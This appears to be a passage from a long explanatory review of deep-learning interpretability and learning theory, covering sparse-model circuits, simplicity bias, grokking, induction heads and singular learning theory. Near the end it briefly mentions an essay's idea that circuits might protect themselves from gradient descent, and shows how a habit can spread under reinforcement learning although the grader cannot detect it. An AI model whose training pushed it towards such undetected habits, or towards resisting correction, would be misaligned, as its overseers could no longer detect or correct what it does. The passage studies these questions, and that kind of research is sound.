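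They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when the rest of the model was set to its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second's value to the end of the string.

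A circuit for closing lists produced a better test. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two square brackets instead of one. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers are only for illustration):

| Code so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
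|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the model made them. A gears-level explanation should make such predictions possible. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

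Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied in detail took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were simple.

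They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model along with maps that translate between its activations and an ordinary model's. They switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a readable sparse model helps to explain an ordinary one only if the two work in the same way, and so far the evidence for that covers a few simple tasks.

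### A curve instead of a list

Some mechanisms are hard to describe as a list of features even when the features are correct. For example, many documents have a limited line width, so a model that predicts their text must also predict the line breaks. This is difficult because the model receives tokens without their character counts. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, the model should start a new line.

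In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks character counts. They used an attribution graph to find ten features that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a smooth, twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions, and the ten features marked points along it.

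The curve helps the model compare the count with the line's width. An attention head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A circle shows the idea in a simpler form. Let each character take up 2° and let the head add an offset of five characters:

match = cos(2° × (count + 5 − width)).

With a width of 50, the match is 1 at a count of 45 and only 0.64 at a count of 20. The same rotation works for any width. If the counts lay on a straight line through the origin, the head could only multiply count by width, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the width. The small networks that add numbers modulo 113 also compare positions by rotation.

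One head is not enough, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many remain, and the model compares this with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of describing all this through separate features a "complexity tax". The curve does better on Valentine's third test, because someone who forgot one of the ten features could work out roughly where it belongs from its neighbours. But the researchers probably wouldn't have found the curve without the features. They had first tried patching and simple probes, and made no progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. It also helped that a character count is an obvious number to plot, whereas nobody knows what shape to look for with a concept like "harmful request".

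The mechanism also led to a prediction about new inputs. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, sometimes attend instead to "@@", a string that programmers' tools use to mark a changed section of code. Inserting it into the sentence about aluminum drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and many of them diverted the same heads' attention.

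### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so its value depends on how much of it applies to other prompts. Some features do carry over. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the model can get the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They could therefore use what they had learned about the feature from a plain sum to predict its effect in a text that contains no visible sum.

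Other features are less general than their names suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

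Circuits for the name task vary too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by sentence format, although many signals recur across formats. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that even the order of two names can determine whether a circuit carries over. A circuit found using sentences that begin with "Mary and John" scored 0.87 on such sentences, where 1 means it does as well as the whole model, but 0.54 on sentences that begin with "John and Mary". A circuit found using the second kind of sentence scored above 0.9 on both.

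Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this more broadly, across six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the most important 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the circuit typically covered 88.6% of the parts selected for a single prompt. But the parts in the circuit were not specific to the task. With one method of ranking parts, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit.

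Single neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's neuron circuit damaged that task much more than others, but the circuit typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single prompt. We can therefore use one prompt's circuit to predict which large parts will matter on the next prompt, mainly because they matter for almost everything, but we can't predict most of the neurons that will matter.

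Part of this inconsistency may come from the methods. Li and Subramani ranked the parts by two methods, and for heads and layers, the two resulting circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts. Circuits for two different tasks, ranked by the same method, shared 56%. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuit for verb agreement did work on new sentences, but those sentences had the same grammatical pattern as the ones used to find it.

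A list of the parts that were active on one prompt is thus a poor guide to other prompts, unless they are very similar. A description of what the parts compute can be a much better guide. Gao and colleagues could predict mistakes on long lists because they knew that the model takes an average, which they could not have learned just by identifying its nine or ninety most important neurons. But researchers chose these examples after finding mechanisms they could understand. Nobody has yet measured how often such predictions are correct on prompts chosen by someone else.

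## Does a preference for simple functions explain what networks learn?

Some researchers start from the learning method instead of tracing circuits. If training reliably produces simple functions, we might be able to predict what a network has learned from its training data alone. A function here is a complete table of inputs and outputs, and it is simple if it has a short description. Researchers first proposed that training favours simple functions to explain why large networks work on new data at all.

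### Networks that can memorise anything

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million weights on it. The network learned the label of every training image and classified 86% of new images correctly. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings. It again learned every label, which it could do only by memorizing them. It classified 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing.

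This is a problem for the classical explanation of why learning works, which depends on how many functions the learner can choose from. Suppose a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it gets *m* random training examples right by luck is (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If the learner chooses from *N* functions, the chance that any function this bad fits all the examples is at most *N* times that. Setting this chance to 5% gives

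ε = (ln *N* + ln 20) / *m*,

so we can be 95% confident that a function that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε. For a learner that chooses from 1,000 functions and fits 64 examples, the limit is 15%. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and if it can compute every function of them, *N* is 2¹²⁸. The formula then limits the error rate to 143%, which is no guarantee at all.

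The same is true of real image networks. The experiment with random labels showed that training isn't confined to a small part of what a network could compute, since it also reached functions that fit those labels. The usual precautions against memorising don't explain why these networks do well on new images either. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped the training images, accuracy on new images rose only from 86% to 89%.

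So the network must somehow favour functions that also work on new data over others that fit the training data equally well. Whatever produces this preference is called the network's inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of how much generalization depends on this bias. A rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and we know only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves 0 unchanged too. But the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), calculated modulo 19, fits the three examples just as well and turns 0 into 9. Every possible answer for 0 is equally common among the 19¹⁶ functions that fit, so a learner with no preference among them would do no better than chance.

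### What random weights compute

According to the simplicity account, the preference exists before training starts. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one.

A single neuron shows this on a small scale. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *c* is above zero. If we draw both weights and the constant *c* independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero, we can use geometry to calculate the exact probability of each function. The last column of the table includes only neurons that output no for (0, 0) and yes for (1, 1), as if these were two training examples.

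| Function | Share of all random neurons | Share of those that fit the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% | 0% |
| First input | 4.8% | 31.5% |
| Second input | 4.8% | 31.5% |
| First or second | 4.2% | 27.4% |
| First and second | 1.5% | 9.6% |

"Always yes" and "always no" together make up more than half of the total, compared with the 12.5% they would make up if all 16 functions of two inputs were equally common. They are common because a large positive or negative *c* is enough to produce them. "First and second" is rare because *c* has to outweigh each weight alone but not both together.

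In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew up to ten billion sets of random weights for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and counted how often each function came up. The network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If these were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10¹⁸, but some came up many times. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the nth most common has 1/n of that. If the rule also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

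The common functions were all simple. We can write a function of seven inputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each possible input. Its complexity, K(*f*), is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string of 128 zeros has a short program, while a string of coin tosses usually needs about 128 bits. No procedure can compute K exactly for every string, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used approximations such as how well the string compresses. A theorem about simple input-output maps led them to expect that

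P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*),

where P(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute *f*, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so 20 extra bits lower it about a million times. Programs typed at random behave similarly: a particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million tries, and a 40-bit program about once in a trillion. But the formula is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. The theorem also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, only that a bias would have to respect this limit.

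### How strong the preference has to be

A weak preference for simple functions would do little to make simple functions more likely overall, because complicated functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. But if the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as likely as those of complexity 20.

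Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the preference for simple functions to test its effect. They used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, instead of ReLU. In tanh networks, larger random weights make complicated functions more common. They trained networks with small and large starting weights to fit 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64.

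The networks with large starting weights did much worse when the target function was simple. Even in these networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, so even a very strong preference for simplicity can be too weak. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complicated targets. Larger starting weights also made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and the photographs in CIFAR-10.

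Changing the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the preference was responsible. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complicated the learned functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks whose functions had that complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training examples. The results closely matched what training produced. The calculation required knowing the target function, and they could not do it for the images. They published this work as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

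### Does training follow the same odds?

Nobody trains a network by drawing random weights until some fit the data, because it would take far too long. For the simplicity account to work, gradient descent has to find each function about as often as random drawing would, as in the last column of the table.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, checked this by training up to a million networks on the same task. In the main experiment, each network learned from 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then labelled 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results. The same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability when weights are chosen at random from those that fit the training data. The researchers estimated this probability with a mathematical model of very wide networks.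 For the common labellings, the frequency among trained networks and the estimated probability usually agreed within a factor of ten.

This agreement is less surprising than it looks. The trained networks made fewer than two mistakes on average, and mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so the two methods will agree on the common labellings as long as they agree on how hard each of the 100 images is. The agreement is still good evidence that gradient descent adds little bias of its own on this task. Mingard and colleagues found a similar correlation for pictures of clothing, film reviews and several variants of gradient descent. Smaller differences remained and depended on settings such as the learning rate.

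*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) proves that a large network can generalise even without gradient descent, if its weights are chosen uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could choose a real network's weights this way, but the result separates the contribution of the network's design from that of training.

The proof assumes that some small network explains the data. Suppose it has *w* neurons in each of *d* layers, while the large network has *W* neurons in each of *D* layers. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

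1. We can build the small network into the large one by choosing *w* neurons in each layer and giving them the right incoming weights. Extra layers can simply pass the results along.
2. The chosen neurons must almost ignore the spare ones, so their weights from the spare neurons have to be close to zero. This fixes about *w* × *W* weights in each layer.
3. The spare neurons' own incoming weights can take almost any value. The small network therefore corresponds to an enormous range of settings of the large one.
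4. Each new training example rules out more of the settings that compute something wrong. With enough examples, the settings that agree with the small network greatly outnumber the bad ones that are left.

The error rate after *n* examples is at most about *wdWD*/*n*, leaving out constants and logarithms. With *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 10,000 and *D* = 10, the large network has about 900 million weights, but *wdWD* is only 3 million. The omitted factors can be large, but they don't grow with the width of the large network.

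The result also covers wrong labels, but its guarantee is weak. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error is only guaranteed to be below roughly that share multiplied by the network's width, *W*. For a network 10,000 neurons wide, the result therefore guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in 10,000 is wrong.

### Why should simple functions be right?

Even if networks prefer simple functions, that preference explains their success only if simple functions tend to predict new data correctly. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that nobody has shown this. In classical theory, a learner with few functions to choose from is provably unlikely to fit the examples by luck. This guarantee depends on how many functions there are, not on how simple they are, so it would hold equally well for 1,000 extremely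 complicated functions chosen before anyone saw the data. The newer accounts rank individual functions by simplicity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking a function's simplicity to its success on new data. They think that calling the preference "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

They also point out that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The single neuron's probabilities also depend on how we describe its inputs. If we write "no" as −1 instead of 0 in the inputs, the 16 functions stay the same, but the share of "always yes" falls from 27.7% to 10.8%, and that of "first input" rises from 4.8% to 10.8%. "First and second" becomes three times as common.

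The best reply on the missing theorem is one that Valle Pérez and colleagues had already used. It applies to a learner that picks a function as random weights would, keeping only those that fit the data. With a chance of failure of at most δ, its average error rate ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2*m*/δ)) / (*m* − 1),

where P is the probability that random weights get all *m* training labels right. Unlike the formula with *N*, this distinguishes real labels from random ones. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the average P is 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010), and the limit on the error rate is then just over 50%, which is no better than guessing. For handwritten digits in two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained a limit of 13.4% with one design of network. This corresponds to a P of about 10^(−620), which is tiny but vastly larger than the average. The actual error was 2.3%. For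 CIFAR-10 the limit was much less useful, at 48.5% against an actual error of 32%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that limits like these still depend on an assumption about the data, because they are tight only if the learner's preferences suit the data. This is true, but we can check the assumption by estimating P from the training labels. The theorem therefore helps explain why these networks classify new digits well, as long as gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling. It doesn't explain why random weights are so much more likely to produce the real labels than random labels.

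The usual answer is that real data have structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three versions of this answer. The first is that the world is simple, which they find too general to explain much. The second is that people make data simpler when they collect and sort them. The third is that particular kinds of data, such as photographs, contain specific statistical patterns that networks are good at finding. The third version seems the most promising because it could turn out to be false for a given kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite research that found that the bias of ReLU networks suits image recognition but not tabular data.

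Ebtekar and colleagues want a more general justification. They argue that past success can't provide one, because expecting what worked before to work again is itself an inductive bias. They defend a version of Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that favours simple programs. In their version, a program is simple if someone who can look up everything we know could write it briefly. For example, *Hamlet* is a long text, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with one short command.

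They proved that a rival program can predict much better than this method only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data. A rival that takes 100 bits to write down has a total advantage of at most about 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. This is a strong reason to think that no available method would do much better, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictions will be good. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence that current AI systems approximate it preliminary. They consider it an open question whether the advantage that small networks have under random weights extends to short programs in general.

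Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." A learner can have a soft bias, which allows every function but favours some. Wilson shows that, like deep networks, simple linear models with such a bias can fit noise perfectly and still predict well. Their errors can also fall again as they grow beyond the size needed to fit the data.

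Zhang and colleagues had described one such bias in linear models. Suppose a model predicts *y* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, and its only training example has *x₁* = 3, *x₂* = 1 and *y* = 10. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example. Gradient descent that starts from zero always moves in the direction (3, 1), so it ends at *w₁* = 3 and *w₂* = 1. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit, although the training objective includes no preference for small weights.

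Wilson seems right that deep learning is not unusual in this respect, but the objection about description applies to linear models too. If *x₂* is a length in centimetres, recording it in millimetres changes the example to (3, 10). Gradient descent then attributes about 9.2 of the total of 10 to the second quantity, up from 1. We still have to explain why the bias suits the data in the units we happened to use.

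### Functions without gears

If networks do learn the simplest functions that fit their data, that would be a fairly good gears-level explanation of the learner. It includes claims about how weights produce functions, which researchers have tested by sampling weights and by changing where training starts. But it would not be a gears-level explanation of any trained network, because a function in these studies is only a list of answers. The XOR networks A and B give the same four answers and would count as one function, even though they make different mistakes when a unit is removed. The same is true of the Clock and Pizza networks, which both add perfectly.

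One could count the weight settings that produce each mechanism instead of each function, but researchers would first have to find the mechanisms. Madhow and Wang's argument suggests one reason this could be hard. A large network built around a small one as they describe contains many spare neurons with arbitrary incoming weights. These neurons would respond to inputs like any others, but studying their responses would reveal nothing about how the network gets its answers.

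The account also does not settle which of two simple rules a network has learned when both fit the training data. After the two examples in the table, "first input" and "second input" are equally simple and equally likely, and "first or second" is almost as likely. Unless the course of training favours one of them, we have to test the neuron on (0, 1) and (1, 0) or look at its weights. The formula for P(*f*) is not much more help when two rules differ slightly in complexity, because it gives only an upper limit and a different description language could easily change which rule counts as simpler.

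The weight-sparse model closed Python lists by averaging its "open bracket" signal. It could instead have kept track of which brackets were still open. Both rules are short, and they usually agree on short lists. Someone who knew only that networks prefer simple functions might well have guessed the wrong rule. Gao and colleagues had to trace the circuit to find out which one the model used.

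## Can the course of training explain how mechanisms form?

When two rules fit the training data and are about equally simple, the course of training may decide which one a network learns. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed is a good place to study this because it learns two rules in turn. It first memorises the answers to its training questions, and only much later relies on sines and cosines, which also work for new questions.

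### Inside a network that groks

The network could answer its training questions after about 1,400 passes through them, but it did badly on other questions for thousands of passes more. A tester would have seen almost no progress in that time. Nanda and colleagues could see more because they knew which five frequencies the finished network used. At each stage of training they computed the loss with only those frequencies left in the scores, and again with only those frequencies removed. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights. Training fell into three phases:

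1. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised. The training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed, so the network was not yet using them.
2. From then until about pass 9,400, the general circuit formed. Removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, and scores made from those frequencies alone became more accurate. The squared weights shrank, but the loss on new questions hardly moved.
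3. From about pass 9,400 to pass 14,000, the memorised answers faded. The squared weights dropped sharply, and so did the loss on new questions.

The sudden improvement was therefore the end of a gradual process. The general circuit was mostly in place before the third phase, but the memorised part still added errors to the scores on new questions. But nobody could have used these two losses to forecast the change, because computing them requires the frequencies of the finished network.

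### Cheap and expensive circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that the switch depends on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours whichever circuit produces confident right answers with the smallest weights. In their account, the memorising circuit forms faster, but the general one needs smaller weights to be equally confident. Training therefore finds the memorising circuit first and then gradually moves to the general one.

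Memorising takes more squared weight with every extra training question, because each adds an answer to store, while the general circuit uses the same trigonometric algorithm however many questions there are. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes 0.5 units of squared weight per question and the general circuit always takes 1,000. The two are then equal at 2,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, memorising needs less squared weight than the general circuit, at 500 units. With 3,800 it takes 1,900, so the general circuit needs less.

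Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict two behaviours that nobody had observed. In the first, ungrokking, a grokked network continues training on a small subset of its old questions. Memorising those questions then takes smaller weights than the general solution, so the network should lose its ability to answer new ones. In the second, semi-grokking, a network trained on close to the critical amount of data might improve late but only partly. They found both in experiments on modular addition. Changing the strength of weight decay affected how fast networks ungrokked but not how far, as one would expect if weight decay only drives the switch and the relative size of the weights each solution needs decides its direction. They also checked these sizes, using networks trained on random answers to measure what pure memorising requires.

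This is a gears-level theory of training. It specifies parts and how they compete, and it could easily have failed when the researchers changed the data. But it doesn't cover every case of grokking. In *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced late generalisation in a two-layer network without any weight decay. In their account, the network first fits the data using the features its random starting weights supply, and only later learns better ones. So two mechanisms may produce similar curves, and the curves alone don't show which is at work.

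### Why induction heads appear abruptly

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, give a language model a simple way to learn from its prompt. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, and that each name is one token. Two attention heads then work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the one after it. The vector for "Lovelace" now records that "Ada" came before it.
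2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for a token that followed an earlier "Ada", and so attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the output and raises its score.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found that these heads appear abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. The loss on the 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it. One-layer models showed no such change, because step 2 needs the output of an earlier layer.

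Two things happening at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let every attention head see the previous token directly, which makes step 1 unnecessary. The abrupt change then came earlier, and it occurred even in one-layer models. Knowing the mechanism let them shift the timing of the change, at least in small models. For large models, most of their evidence was correlational.

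The dependence between the heads also suggests why the change is abrupt. Let *a* be the strength of the previous-token head and *b* the strength of the induction head, and suppose that together they do a fraction *ab* of the job. With a loss of ½(1 − *ab*)², gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*, so while either is tiny, the other grows very slowly. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, the pair does only about 1% of the job after 48 steps, but 91% after another 35.

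In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) artificially supplied parts of the induction circuit throughout the training of a small transformer. They identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change that occurs when induction heads form.

### How much room a solution has

Circuit efficiency depends on the size of a solution's weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead deals with how precisely the weights must be set. In a network with a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the loss is below 0.01 when *w* is between −0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 makes this range ten times narrower. If the loss is *w*⁴, the same change makes the range only about 3.2 times narrower, which leaves a much wider range of weights that are nearly as good as the best one.

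The theory's measure of this is the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is ½ for a loss of *w*² and ¼ for *w*⁴. In classical statistical models, each weight adds ½ to λ. Neural networks are more degenerate, meaning many combinations of their weights can change with little or no effect on the output, so their λ is lower. The simplicity account also depends on the number of weight settings, but it includes all those that produce a given function, whereas λ describes only those near one solution.

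For *n* training examples, each region of weights has a free energy of approximately

*n*L + λ log *n*,

where L is the average loss of the best solution in the region. An ideal Bayesian learner, which chooses weights in proportion to their probability given the data, favours the region with the lowest free energy. A difference of *d* makes one region e^*d* times as probable as the other. Suppose solution A is crude but degenerate, while solution B is accurate but needs many precise weights:

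| Training examples | A: L = 0.10, λ = 10 | B: L = 0.05, λ = 50 | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169.1 | 395.4 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 7,000 | 788.5 | 792.7 | A, by about 63 to 1 |
| 7,200 | 808.8 | 804.1 | B, by about 113 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,092.1 | 960.5 | B, overwhelmingly |

The accuracy term grows in proportion to the data while the other term grows only logarithmically, so the odds must eventually favour B. Near the switching point, 3% more data reverses the odds. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the switching point but would not prevent the switch.

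*Singular Learning Theory and the Geometry of Neural Network Interpretability* (2026) presents the theory as the missing explanation of why circuits emerge, which interpretability researchers lack even though they observe, name and ablate circuits. Measurements so far support a more modest claim. Researchers can estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly near a trained solution and recording how much the loss rises. These estimates are accurate in deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinearity and whose exact λ values are known.

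*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied the small networks that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition. During training, the loss stayed level for a while, then dropped suddenly as the estimated λ rose. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used λ to divide the training of a two-layer language model into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, and then learned longer phrases. It next formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads. λ mostly rose, but it fell slightly while the previous-token heads formed, so training does not always move from simpler solutions to more complicated ones.

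The formula describes how an ideal learner's preference changes as it gets more data, but the experiments follow gradient descent from step to step, and no general theorem guarantees that the two agree. Researchers can use a change in λ to decide when to look for a new mechanism, but λ is a single number, and Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to recognise the heads.

### A mechanics of learning

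Simon and colleagues think that such results are early parts of a physics of training, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence, each with a parallel in physics:

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that mathematicians can solve exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the problem | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
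| Simple empirical laws | The steady fall in loss as networks and data grow | Kepler's and Boyle's laws |
| Theories of training settings | Rules for choosing a large network's settings from a small one's | Scaling analysis |
| Behaviour shared across systems | Similar representations in different models | Similar behaviour of different materials near a phase transition |

The two-number model of the induction circuit, with its product *ab*, is the smallest deep linear network. It belongs to the first line, and its advantage is that it is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

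The edge of stability is an example of an empirical law. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl with curvature *s*. In such a bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and *s* = 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots but halves the distance. With *s* = 25, it is −1.5, so each step lands further away than the last. The border is at *s* = 2/η, here 20. When researchers train networks on all the data at once, the steepest curvature often rises to about this value and then hovers there, although the training rule includes no such target. The learning rate alone is therefore often enough to predict the steepest curvature of a network with millions of weights.

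Hendrycks and Hiscott expect large networks to be too complex for mechanistic explanation, and others doubt that a fundamental theory of deep learning is possible. Simon and colleagues accept that training is nonlinear, that everything in it interacts, and that real data are hard to describe simply. They reply that there are regularities beneath this complexity, and that full access to the training process makes them easier to find. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, so today's reliance on trial and error is not evidence that a theory of deep learning can't exist.

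Their reply works because they don't ask for a full explanation, only for mathematics that correctly predicts average behaviour and coarse statistics. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. They also compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Physics constrains what organisms can do, but nobody could work out the anatomy of a frog from it. Similarly, a theory that perfectly predicted the loss and curvature of Zhong's addition networks might still not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

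Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas but, like the ideal gas law, doesn't describe the mechanism behind that relationship. Simon and colleagues recognise this problem and want learning mechanics to eventually derive its laws from the equations of training, much as physicists explained the gas laws by the motion of molecules. Where researchers have done this, they have a gears-level model of how networks learn, but not of what any one network computes.

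### What counts as a circuit?

Varma and colleagues treat circuits as competitors, each with its own efficiency, but gradient descent acts on individual weights, changing each according to its own effect on the loss. In the addition network, researchers could separate the general circuit from the memorised answers because the general circuit used only a few frequencies. In most networks there is no known way to make that separation, and a single weight may serve several purposes.

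*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) began from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units of selection during training, and some might even act to protect themselves from gradient descent. At first the picture seemed to need only a formal rule for drawing the boundary around a circuit. The pseudonymous writer came to think that drawing this boundary is the main problem, because the picture's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. The obvious definitions also seem inconsistent with one another.

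The essay's tentative solution is to work backwards, first finding what training selects together and then calling that a circuit. In the two-head model, for example, the pressure on *a* is proportional to *b*, so the two heads strengthen together, and if *b* fell to zero, training would no longer sustain *a*. Such a definition would at least fit how gradient descent works. But parts can also strengthen together because the same data happen to exercise both, so researchers would still have to change one part and see what training does to the other.

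### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

Researchers can avoid the problem by following traits of behaviour instead of circuits. They do this when studying reinforcement learning, which developers use after a language model has learned to predict text. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model.

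A simplified example shows how a habit can spread during training. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts show some habit. Attempts with the habit succeed 60% of the time and others 50%, and in each round the model learns to imitate its successes. The odds of the habit then grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round. After 26 rounds, more than half of the attempts show it, even if the grader can't detect it.

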